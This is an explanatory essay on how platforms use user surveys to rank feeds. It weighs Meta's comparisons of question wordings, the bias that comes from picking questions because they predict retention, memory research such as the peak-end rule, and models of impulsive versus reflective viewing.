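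People also change their answers to look better. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) asked university graduates about their studies and checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates randomly assigned to a web form admitted to more embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Surveys inside an app should have less of this problem because they have no interviewer, but people may still want to look good to themselves.

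Some supporters of surveys see this as a strength. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview by Hendrix (2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer says that surveys get closer to what people "want to want". People will say they want more informative posts even when they click on worse ones. That may be a real aspiration, or it may be what a sensible person is supposed to say, and the survey records the same answer either way.

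The answers also don't always favour better content. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) reported that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". In his experience, the answers to most such questions correlate closely with engagement. But when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Both findings can be true, because people may think a false story was worth their time and still rate other political posts higher.

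### Meta's three questions

Bakhshi and colleagues made the most detailed public comparison of wordings. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they ran three separate surveys under the same conditions. They collected 63,708 answers about returning "to view more posts like this", 58,872 about whether a video matched the user's interests, and 76,263 about whether it was worth the user's time.

An October 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues reports two correlations between the questions with 95% confidence intervals that don't contain them. The correlation between returning and "worth your time" is 0.63, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.75, and the correlation between returning and interest match is 0.58, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.70. The version published in May 2026 keeps both correlations and corrects the intervals to 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60.

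The team calculated these correlations from each user's average answer to each question within a type of content, such as fashion, not from pairs of answers about the same video. Someone who picks the top option for everything would have high averages on both questions, so part of the correlation may come from how people tend to use the scale.

But habits can't easily explain why the correlations change with the content. For practical or motivational videos, answers to the question about returning correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). For subjects such as celebrities and technology, the correlation with interest match was stronger (0.65, against 0.51 for "worth your time"). People seem to answer the three questions differently depending on what they have watched.

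Bakhshi and colleagues also argue that the answers about returning are largely independent of engagement. The mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was below 0.15 for every type of engagement. For normally distributed quantities, mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the unit. A value below 0.15 therefore doesn't rule out a moderate link, though the real links may be much weaker.

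The team then tested which answers helped predict whether the user would return the next day. A user counted as returning if they watched more videos than the least active 5% of active users. The basic model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, the user's reactions to the video, the video's topic, and the user's age group and time on the platform. The table shows how well the model predicted returns after adding each survey answer. "Little history" means users with limited past engagement. The percentages have margins of error of up to 0.4 points for all users and 1.5 points for those with little history.

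| Survey answer added | Correct, all users | Correct, little history | AUC, all users | AUC, little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It is particularly useful for people with little history on the platform. For them, answering "Very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

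The result is less surprising given that this question asked people whether they intended to return, while the other two don't mention returning. Bakhshi and colleagues based the question on a psychological theory that intentions strongly predict behaviour, and then checked whether people had returned.

The scales also differ, since only the question about returning has a neutral option. Some of the difference in prediction could come from the answer options rather than the wording, and the comparison can't separate the two.

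### The live test

The team next trained a model to predict the answers about returning and used it to adjust the ranking of videos. The team raised a video's score when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered it when the chance was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged. They chose these thresholds so that about 80% of the raised videos would actually have had a positive answer and about 60% of the lowered videos would have had a negative one.

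A 14-day experiment produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
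| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper labels the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense, since sessions per user is a count. If they are percentages, the new ranking added about three sessions for every 10,000, and plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 5.6. Even three in 10,000 can matter to a company with billions of sessions, but it is weak evidence of whether a typical user was better off.

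The fall in complaints is larger and more encouraging, but the model's inputs also included signs of negative feedback and predictions of engagement, so some of the fall may have come from those rather than from the survey answers. The paper lists only the statistically significant changes. The team didn't test rankings based on the other two questions, so a "worth your time" model might have reduced complaints just as much. Meta doesn't rely only on the question about returning, since it also uses an interest survey to rank Reels.

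### Choosing a question because it predicts retention

Bakhshi and colleagues count it as validation when survey answers predict retention. This is a standard test, because answers to a question that measures something real should predict behaviour that depends on it. There is also some reason to think retention reflects value. In Hendrix's interview, Jonathan Stray, another contributor to the workshop summary, argues that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

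The objection to keeping only the questions that predict retention is that platforms wanted surveys partly as a check on retention and engagement. Whatever brings people back will tend to score well on such a survey.

This can go wrong. Suppose people return for two unrelated and equally important reasons, habit and the worth of the videos. Answers to question A reflect worth plus some noise, while answers to question B reflect worth and habit equally, plus the same amount of noise.

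| Question | Correlation with worth | Correlation with returning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.82 |

A company that picks the survey question whose answers best correlate with users returning will choose question B, although question A better measures whether the videos were worth watching. If people returned only because the videos were worth watching, and not out of habit, the company would choose A. So the method is sound to the extent that people return for reasons they would endorse, and a retention test can't show whether they do.

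The length of the test matters as well. Facebook once removed some of its ranking adjustments for quality, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A 14-day test could easily have led even a company that cared only about retention to choose the worse version. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that their results don't by themselves establish longer-run value for users, though the title still includes the phrase "Long-Term User Value".

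Some companies can ask about an outcome outside the app, though few feeds have a purpose as clear as a dating app's. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points to the dating app Hinge, which surveys users about how their dates went. A good date is close to what people came for, and it doesn't depend on how often they open the app afterwards.

### "Good for the world"

Companies also choose questions because the answers agree with their existing quality scores. Several platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording for this purpose. Cunningham says this is how platforms end up with awkward questions such as "is this good for the world?"

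One motive for this, he writes, is that platforms want less misinformation and abuse in their feeds but don't want to look as if they are judging content themselves. He says that in 2020 Facebook told engineers working on its feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead. A survey question allows a company to say that its users dislike a post. According to the workshop summary, a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

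It is useful to check whether users' answers match fact-checkers' verdicts, because fact-checkers can review only a small share of posts. If the two match, users' answers could help assess the rest. Results from Facebook's question about whether a comment was high or low quality are encouraging. Comments that people rated highly scored lower on measures of bullying and incivility, and models trained on the answers reportedly performed well in languages other than English.

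If a team chooses a survey question because the answers agree with its quality score, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the score was right. Suppose the team tries ten questions and keeps the one whose answers best match its misinformation score. It can truthfully report that users consider the flagged posts bad for the world. If it had kept "Was this informative?" instead, it might have reported that users approved of many of the same posts. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the team had fixed the wording before seeing any answers.

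"Good for the world" is also a strange measure of satisfaction. To answer, people have to judge a post's effects on everyone else, which they mostly can't see. And someone can enjoy a cruel joke while thinking the world would be better without it.

Facebook weighed users' survey answers against retention. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. The company trained a model to predict those answers and moved the worst posts down the feed. This made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

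In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in the feed, sessions didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Even so, the number of sessions influenced how strongly Facebook demoted the posts it had identified from users' answers.

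## How does a rating in the moment differ from a judgment afterwards?

Timing can change an answer even when the wording stays the same. Some surveys appear right after a video, while others cover a whole visit and sometimes appear only at the start of the next visit. A viewer who was bored for most of an evening may remember it fondly because of one very funny clip.

The usual terms for this come from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). "Utility" here means how good or bad something is for a person, which can refer to several things:

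- *Experienced utility*: how good or bad an experience feels, moment by moment, while it lasts.
- *Remembered utility*: how good or bad the person later judges the whole experience to have been.
- *Decision utility*: how much weight an outcome carries in the person's choices, which observers infer from what the person chooses.

Clicks and watch time are evidence of decision utility. A survey at the end of a session measures remembered utility. A survey about a 20-second clip also relies on memory, but there is so little to remember that the answer should be close to experienced utility.

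The paper shows how choice and experience can differ by describing a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as willing to use that toaster as the other one. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good, although one hurts him. People with normal memories avoid this mistake, but their choices still depend on their memories, which can be wrong in predictable ways.

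### Adding up the moments

To say that a memory is wrong, researchers need something to compare it with. Kahneman and colleagues use total utility, which adds up how each moment felt, weighted by how long it lasted:

total utility = u₁ × t₁ + u₂ × t₂ + u₃ × t₃ + …

Each u is how good or bad a stretch of time felt, and each t is how long it lasted. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly imagined a machine that continuously recorded a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve is the total pleasure.

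The paper proves that totals of this kind follow from three assumptions:

- Time that feels neither good nor bad adds nothing. The scale therefore needs a true zero.
- Making any moment better never makes the whole experience worse.
- Replacing part of an experience with a better part always improves the whole, whatever came before or after.

These assumptions allow researchers to add up the moments after converting the ratings to a suitable scale. To add the raw ratings, researchers must also assume that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9.

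In this theory the order of the moments doesn't matter, because Kahneman and colleagues argue that the rating of each moment already includes the effect of what came before. For example, a long walk is more appealing after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, but it would also feel better, so people would rate it higher during the walk.

That reply works for feelings but not for videos. The tenth cookery clip in a row may feel much duller than the first, so a company can't calculate the total for a session by adding up the clips' usual ratings. It would need to know how the user felt during each clip in that session.

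YouTube's "valued watchtime" is a rough version of such a total. It counts minutes spent on videos rated below four stars as zero, so a session can never have a negative total, however unpleasant most of it was.

### Peaks, endings and length

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compared how people felt during short, plotless films with how they rated the experience afterwards. Half of the 16 films were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions with much the same content, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. Participants moved a knob while watching to show how they felt, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort.

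A simple formula, now called the peak-end rule, predicted these overall ratings well:

remembered utility ≈ (most intense moment + final moment) ÷ 2

Its predictions correlated at 0.77 with the overall ratings of pleasant films and at 0.69 with those of unpleasant ones. Once the peak and the end were accounted for, the length of a film made almost no difference to its overall rating, even though the longer films offered more than twice as much pleasure or discomfort. The researchers called this duration neglect.

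In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether this affects choices. Thirty-two male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. Half the students did the longer trial first.

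The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so having to report the pain as it happened doesn't explain the result.

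The researchers concluded that people mostly knew how long the trials had lasted but ignored it when choosing. The evidence for this is mixed. Six students thought the longer trial had been shorter and nine reported no difference, so some may have misremembered the length rather than ignored it. Other experiments suggest that people can use the length when they have it in front of them, because those who saw written descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always preferred the one with less pain.

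### Colonoscopies and holidays

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked patients to rate their pain every minute during procedures that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The total pain patients later reported correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak pain and their pain at the end, but at only 0.03 with the procedure's duration.

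*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) describes a later randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

| Measure | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
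|---|---|---|
| Peak pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The easier ending made patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant, but the trial is weaker evidence that they remembered a greater total amount of pain as less. Procedures in the extended group were less than a minute longer on average, and those patients also reported slightly less pain in the earlier stages. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other, so the extended group probably didn't suffer more in total.

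The effect on behaviour was also uncertain. Chance could easily explain the five-point difference in return rates. After the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what it had found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the plausible range for that increase was 2% to 96%.

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) asked students to predict how they would feel on holiday, report their feelings while they were away, and later recall how it had been. The students predicted and remembered more positive feelings, and also more negative ones, than they reported during the holiday. Only their memories directly predicted whether they wanted to take a similar holiday again.

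If people return to apps for the same reason they repeat holidays, retention depends more on how they remember sessions than on how the sessions felt. Choosing survey questions because they predict retention, as Meta did, would then favour questions about remembered utility. But memory may matter less for apps, because people often open them out of habit, whereas they put some thought into choosing a holiday.

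### Asking people during the day

In a laboratory, researchers can have people rate their feelings continuously during a two-minute film. To study ordinary life, researchers often use experience sampling, which means asking people at moments during the day what they are doing and how they feel. Early studies used pagers, and most now use phones.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used this method with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants received short surveys at four or five random times a day and rated their agreement with a statement such as "I feel happy" from 1 to 6. At the end, they looked back and judged how happy they had been. The researchers collected 131,575 sets of momentary answers, about 70 per person.

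The method avoids asking people to remember a whole month, but it isn't well suited to studying one app. If someone gets five surveys a day between 7 am and 6.30 pm, and uses an app for 45 minutes within those hours each day, only about nine surveys in four weeks would arrive while they were using it. Those might show how the app usually makes them feel, but not how their feelings changed during a session. Surveys that stop at 6.30 pm also miss any scrolling in bed at night.

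More frequent questions would cover more of a session but also interrupt it. In the cold-water, film and colonoscopy studies, continuous ratings had little or no effect on people's later judgments, but those participants couldn't leave or do something else. A question between two videos might prompt someone to notice the time and close the app.

In the day reconstruction method, which Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2004, participants divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and write down when each began and ended. They then record what they were doing, who was with them and how they felt. Because they do this afterwards, the method doesn't interrupt their day. Researchers can weight the feelings in each episode by its length to estimate the total for the day.

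This covers the evening and costs less than weeks of surveys, but it brings back some of the memory errors that experience sampling avoids. It may also miss a lot of phone use. Someone might remember an hour of videos after dinner as an episode, but not 20 two-minute checks of Instagram during work.

### Peaks and ends, or just the average?

The peak-end rule, that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, has held up well. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier research. Peak and end experiences correlated at 0.58 with later judgments (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66). The plain average of all the moments correlated with them about as strongly, and duration had almost no effect.

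A pleasant evening usually has a high average rating, a high peak and a good ending, so all three predict a good memory. The average also ignores length, since ten minutes at 6 and two hours at 6 have the same average. Even if the average predicted memories better than the peak and ending did, people would still be neglecting duration.

Researchers can test which rule people follow by constructing cases where the rules give different results. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, taken every five minutes. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The second adds five minutes of discomfort and raises the sum from 15 to 19, but it lowers the average from 5 to 4.75 and the peak-end score from 8 to 6. People judged the second series much less unpleasant, which fits the peak-end rule best. However, the experiment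 did not test how people judge their own pain.

In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. If peak and final pain were unrelated, the best combination of the two would correlate with remembered discomfort at 0.55, and a moderate positive correlation between them would lower that figure.

Scharbert and colleagues' study of everyday happiness also favours the average. The table shows how much of the variation in people's later judgments their momentary ratings explained.

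| Question after four weeks | Average alone | Average, highest and last rating |
|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average response to "I feel happy"? | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The best and last moments added little, and nothing detectable when people were asked for an average. So the wording can bring memory closer to experience, but people asked for their average response still overstated their happiness by about a third of a standard deviation and their anxiety by about two thirds. When asked about the past four weeks instead, they overstated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations.

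This study compared different people, whereas a platform usually wants to know which of one person's sessions was better. Cheerful people tend to give high ratings both during the month and afterwards, which makes the average rating during the month look like a good predictor of the later judgment. That average could be less useful for comparing two days of the same person. The film study compared experiences within the same person, and the peak-end rule worked well there.

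The type of experience may matter too. The early experiments used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and the participants were passive. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film with both pleasant and violent scenes. The students rated the film as a whole, then rated each part from memory, and rated the whole film again about a week later.

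Right after the film, the rating of its best moment explained 42% of the variation in overall ratings, and the average rating of its parts explained 29%. A week later, the best moment explained 24% and the average 46%. The ending didn't predict the overall rating at either time. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 40 students, who also rated each part from memory. But if the pattern is real, a single excellent clip would raise ratings more in a survey straight after a session than in one a week later.

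People's judgments of whole days also seem to follow the average of how they felt. Miron-Shatz (2009) used day reconstruction in three national samples. According to a summary in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), the time-weighted average best predicted how people judged their day, and people largely ignored how the day had ended. For difficult mental work, *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort, but the total did not.

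### Two sessions of ten clips

These rules can give very different results for the same session. In session A, a viewer watches ten clips of equal length and each feels like a 6 out of 10. In session B, the first eight clips feel like a 3, the ninth like a 9 and the last like an 8. Session C contains only the last two clips of session B.

| Measure | Session A | Session B | Session C |
|---|---|---|---|
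| Total, if 0 is neutral | 60 | 41 | 17 |
| Total, if 5 is neutral | 10 | −9 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Peak-end | 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Session A feels better than session B in total and on average, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember B as much better. Even if memory gave equal weight to the average and the peak-end score, B would score 6.3, which is still higher than A.

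The two totals show why the scale needs a true zero. If 0 is neutral, session B was pleasant overall, though less pleasant than A, but if 5 is neutral, it was worse for the viewer than doing nothing. A survey that only asks for a rating from one to five stars doesn't establish which point is neutral.

Suppose a platform trains its ranking model on ratings given at the end of each session, and that memory follows the peak-end rule. Raising the eight weak clips in session B from 3 to 6 would add 24 points to the total but nothing to the rating. Raising the last clip from 8 to 9 would add one point to the total but half a point to the rating. The model would learn to look for one outstanding clip and a strong finish, but not to improve the rest.

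In practice, the platform doesn't know which clip will be last, because the viewer decides when to leave. If viewers are equally likely to leave after any of the ten clips, session B's average peak-end score is 4.15, because most people leave before the good clips. Session A still gets 6, so it now scores higher than B.

But the model could also change the order. If it shows the clip that feels like a 9 first, then the eight weak clips and then the 8, the average peak-end score rises to 6.55, because viewers who leave in the middle still remember the great clip. The model would then rank this session above A, although viewers would experience an average total of 23 points before leaving, compared with 33 in session A (with 0 as neutral).

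If people instead remember a session by its plain average, the reordered session scores about 4.8 and the model chooses A. So whether end-of-session ratings would teach a model to serve filler depends on which rule describes how people remember a feed. Real viewers also leave when they are bored, which would penalize long runs of weak clips under either rule.

### How long was the session?

Duration neglect is a problem whichever rule is right. If every clip feels like a 6, a 15-minute session and a two-hour session should get the same rating, and a model trained on those ratings could not learn that the longer session went on too long. Kahneman and colleagues thought duration might matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than expected, so a two-hour session may get a lower rating from someone who expected a short one than from someone who scrolls for two hours every night.

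*Back to Bentham?* suggests asking people separately how an experience felt on average and how long it lasted, then combining the two. A platform already knows the length, so it would only have to ask about the average feeling.

Multiplying the rating by the time spent would reward long sessions. A second hour rated 6 adds as much to the total as the first, even if the viewer would have rated an hour talking to a friend 8. A fair comparison needs to include what the person would otherwise have done and how tired they feel the next day. A platform observes neither, and people may also care about things other than how their time felt.

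None of the experiments described here used a feed that people could scroll and leave as they liked. The short films are similar in length to online videos, but participants couldn't skip them. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026) examines the rule in a word-learning app, where people work through exercises instead of watching whatever comes next.

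A platform could compare ratings in the moment with later judgments by asking some users to rate individual clips during a session, then the whole session when it ends and again a week later. A second group would answer only the later questions, which would show whether rating the clips had changed people's memories. The platform would probably have to pay participants, since few users answer even one question and this test needs many answers from each person.

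## Which judgment would count as what the user values on reflection?

A platform could get answers to all its survey questions and still not know which to use. Suppose a man watches short videos for two hours one evening and enjoys them throughout. By the next morning he can hardly remember any of them and thinks the evening was a waste. He would sincerely have reported a good evening if surveyed during the session and a bad one if surveyed at breakfast.

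Philosophers and psychologists have given four main answers to the question of which judgment should count. The table shows what each answer would require a survey to do, with made-up questions for the man in the example.

| What counts | Question | When to ask | Information or thought needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each moment felt | "How do you feel right now?" | Repeatedly, during the evening and the next day | None |
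| His own verdict on the whole | "How satisfied are you with how you spent last night?" | The next day or later | Whatever he remembers, plus a moment's thought |
| What he wants himself to want | "Which evening would you want yourself to choose?" | Away from the app | Enough thought to tell a wish from an urge |
| What he would want for himself if he knew everything relevant | "Knowing all this, would you want last night to go the same way?" | After he has seen the facts | How the evening felt, what it cost him, and what the alternatives were like |

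### How the evening felt

*Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment felt, calculated from a dense record of those moments. The ratings are subjective, but a fixed rule combines them, so the person's later opinion of the period doesn't affect the result.

By this standard the man had a good evening. If he would have rated it 7 out of 10 throughout, and 5 is neutral, then two hours at two points above neutral add up to 4. It doesn't matter that he forgot the videos. The electric shocks from the faulty toaster hurt the man with amnesia even though he forgot them, and if forgotten pain counts, forgotten pleasure should too.

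The same method can also count against the videos. If they made him sleep badly and he felt like a 4 for the first four hours of the next day, those hours add up to −4 and cancel the whole gain. A survey that stops when the session ends would miss this.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, examines the assumptions behind such totals and finds two especially doubtful. One is that researchers can add up moments regardless of what surrounds them, and the other is that it doesn't matter when a moment occurs. Many people would disagree with both. Two pleasant hours of videos seem worth less the night before a job interview than the night after, even if they feel exactly the same.

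The method also reduces each moment to a single number, although someone can laugh at a clip while feeling uneasy about the time spent watching it. According to Mitrouchev, Kahneman considered this a tolerable oversimplification.

Ratings in the moment also leave out anything a person learns later. Suppose the man spent ten minutes watching a moving video of a drowning dog being rescued, then read at breakfast that the people filming had thrown the dog in. His pleasure was real, but he could reasonably think less of those ten minutes now.

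### His verdict the next morning

Kahneman used to consider such later verdicts a poor substitute for ratings in the moment. In a lecture reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, he said that the answer to "How was it?" is not a very good guide.

By 2018 Kahneman had changed his mind about what people want. Mitrouchev quotes an interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in which Kahneman said that people "don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He said they want to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he added that a moment is gone in an instant and that memory is "the only thing we get to keep".

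He didn't then say that life satisfaction was the right measure. In 2022 he described himself as baffled, because his theory of wellbeing didn't match what people wanted for themselves and he had no theory to replace it.

Kahneman's remarks give two reasons to rate the evening lower. The first is that the man kept nothing from it, but by that reasoning most lunches would be worthless too, since people forget them, and few would accept that. The second, that he is dissatisfied with the evening, is harder to dismiss. He may remember that the videos were fun and still think he should have done something else. In that case his memory is accurate, and he is judging the evening by a different standard.

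Still, what people want is not always good for them. Most students in the cold-water experiment wanted to repeat the longer trial, which contained more pain. The man's verdict may also depend on the day. He might judge an evening harshly on a Tuesday, when he is tired and late for work, but be relaxed about a similar evening when asked on a Sunday. A researcher could ask him several times over a fortnight, but if his opinion doesn't settle, there is no single verdict to record.

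### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

Kahneman's claim that people don't aim for happiness can be tested with hypothetical choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 people in the United States such choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. The researchers asked people which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life. When people answered both questions, their answers agreed 83% of the time on average.

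The disagreements between what people chose and what they expected to make them happier mostly went in one direction, so they can't all have been careless mistakes. Among patients in a doctor's waiting room, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose more money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among students, the figures were 23% and 1%. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of people's choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped explain them. Afterwards, only 7% of the students said any such mismatch had been a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret it.

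The answers also give Kahneman's later view modest support. Among the patients, expected life satisfaction explained 65% of the variation in choices, compared with 55% for how happy they expected to feel during a typical week.

Students' choices matched their expected happiness less often when more was at stake. Among those who expected one option to make them happier, only 5% chose the other when deciding between an apple and an orange, but 38% did when deciding between following their interests and a more practical career. Watching a single clip has low stakes, like choosing a fruit, so asking whether someone enjoyed it may capture most of what they care about. Enjoyment is probably a worse guide to whether they value watching two hours of clips every night for years, which is more like choosing a career.

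The choices in the study were all imagined, and nobody had the next clip already playing. This matters a great deal for an evening of videos, because someone who calmly says in a waiting room that they would go to bed may not do so at eleven at night.

### What he wants himself to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People want things, but they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt's example was an addict who craves a drug and also wants to stop taking it. The addict wants the second desire to win, and when the craving wins instead, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him.

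If the man watching videos is like this addict, his two hours of watching are poor evidence of what he values, even though he only pressed "next". The watching is much better evidence if he wanted to relax and was content to be someone who relaxes this way.

Benjamin and colleagues asked some people what they would choose, then asked a question close to Frankfurt's idea: "which would you want yourself to choose?" The answers differed in 28% of cases. So a survey can pick up the conflict with one extra question, though we can't tell from the study how often people act on either answer.

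In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built recommendation systems around the same distinction. They first asked 898 people to rate how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 posts linking to news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained one set of models to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ones, both from people's reactions to other posts.

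In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts. Each person was then recommended one of ten other articles, selected either at random, by predicted actual preference or by predicted ideal preference. The system using ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the one using actual preferences was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had said they would prefer a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the scores are on a seven-point scale.

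| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People offered the ideal recommendations were also willing to pay 19% more per month for the service.

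People answered the questions about enjoyment and time well spent straight after the same article, yet the two questions favoured different systems. This is encouraging for surveys, because asking about time well spent seems to draw out some of the judgment users would make the next morning. A platform may therefore not have to wait until then to ask.

The experiment can't show which system was better for people, because that depends on which of their answers counts. If only feelings matter, the system based on actual preferences did better by half a point. The system based on ideal preferences also did best on questions that resemble the one behind its training data, and Khambatta and colleagues didn't ask them again the next day. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions may say both that they would ideally read the article and that they feel better off for having read it, whether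 or not they ever open a pension.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 to giving the higher desire the final say. He argued that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and needs some further claim to authority. Suppose the man grew up in a family that treated all rest as laziness. He enjoys his evening, needs it after a hard week, and wants to be someone who would have spent it working. It isn't obvious that a platform should serve his wish to work over his wish to rest.

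### When he can't stop watching

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically what happens when a platform ignores such conflicts. It assumes that the platform wants to help its users but can see only how long they stay.

In their model, each user has a thoughtful side, called system 2, and an impulsive side, called system 1. A session of clips goes like this:

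- After each clip, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) clips.
- Each clip that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if the user spent it elsewhere.
- Each clip has a probability p of hooking system 1, and then the user watches the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", as with crisps.
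- Once system 2 has had enough, the user keeps watching until a clip fails to hook system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, which are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost W each.

Adding this up gives

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and won't open it if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so system 2 wants ten clips. The table shows what happens as the clips become more moreish and nothing else changes.

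| Moreishness (p) | Average clips watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0 (never opens the app) | 0 |

A platform that runs experiments and keeps whatever lengthens sessions will move down this table to 30 clips. The paper's central result is that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app. If the platform then goes one step further, the user quits altogether, even though a long run of earlier results looked successful.

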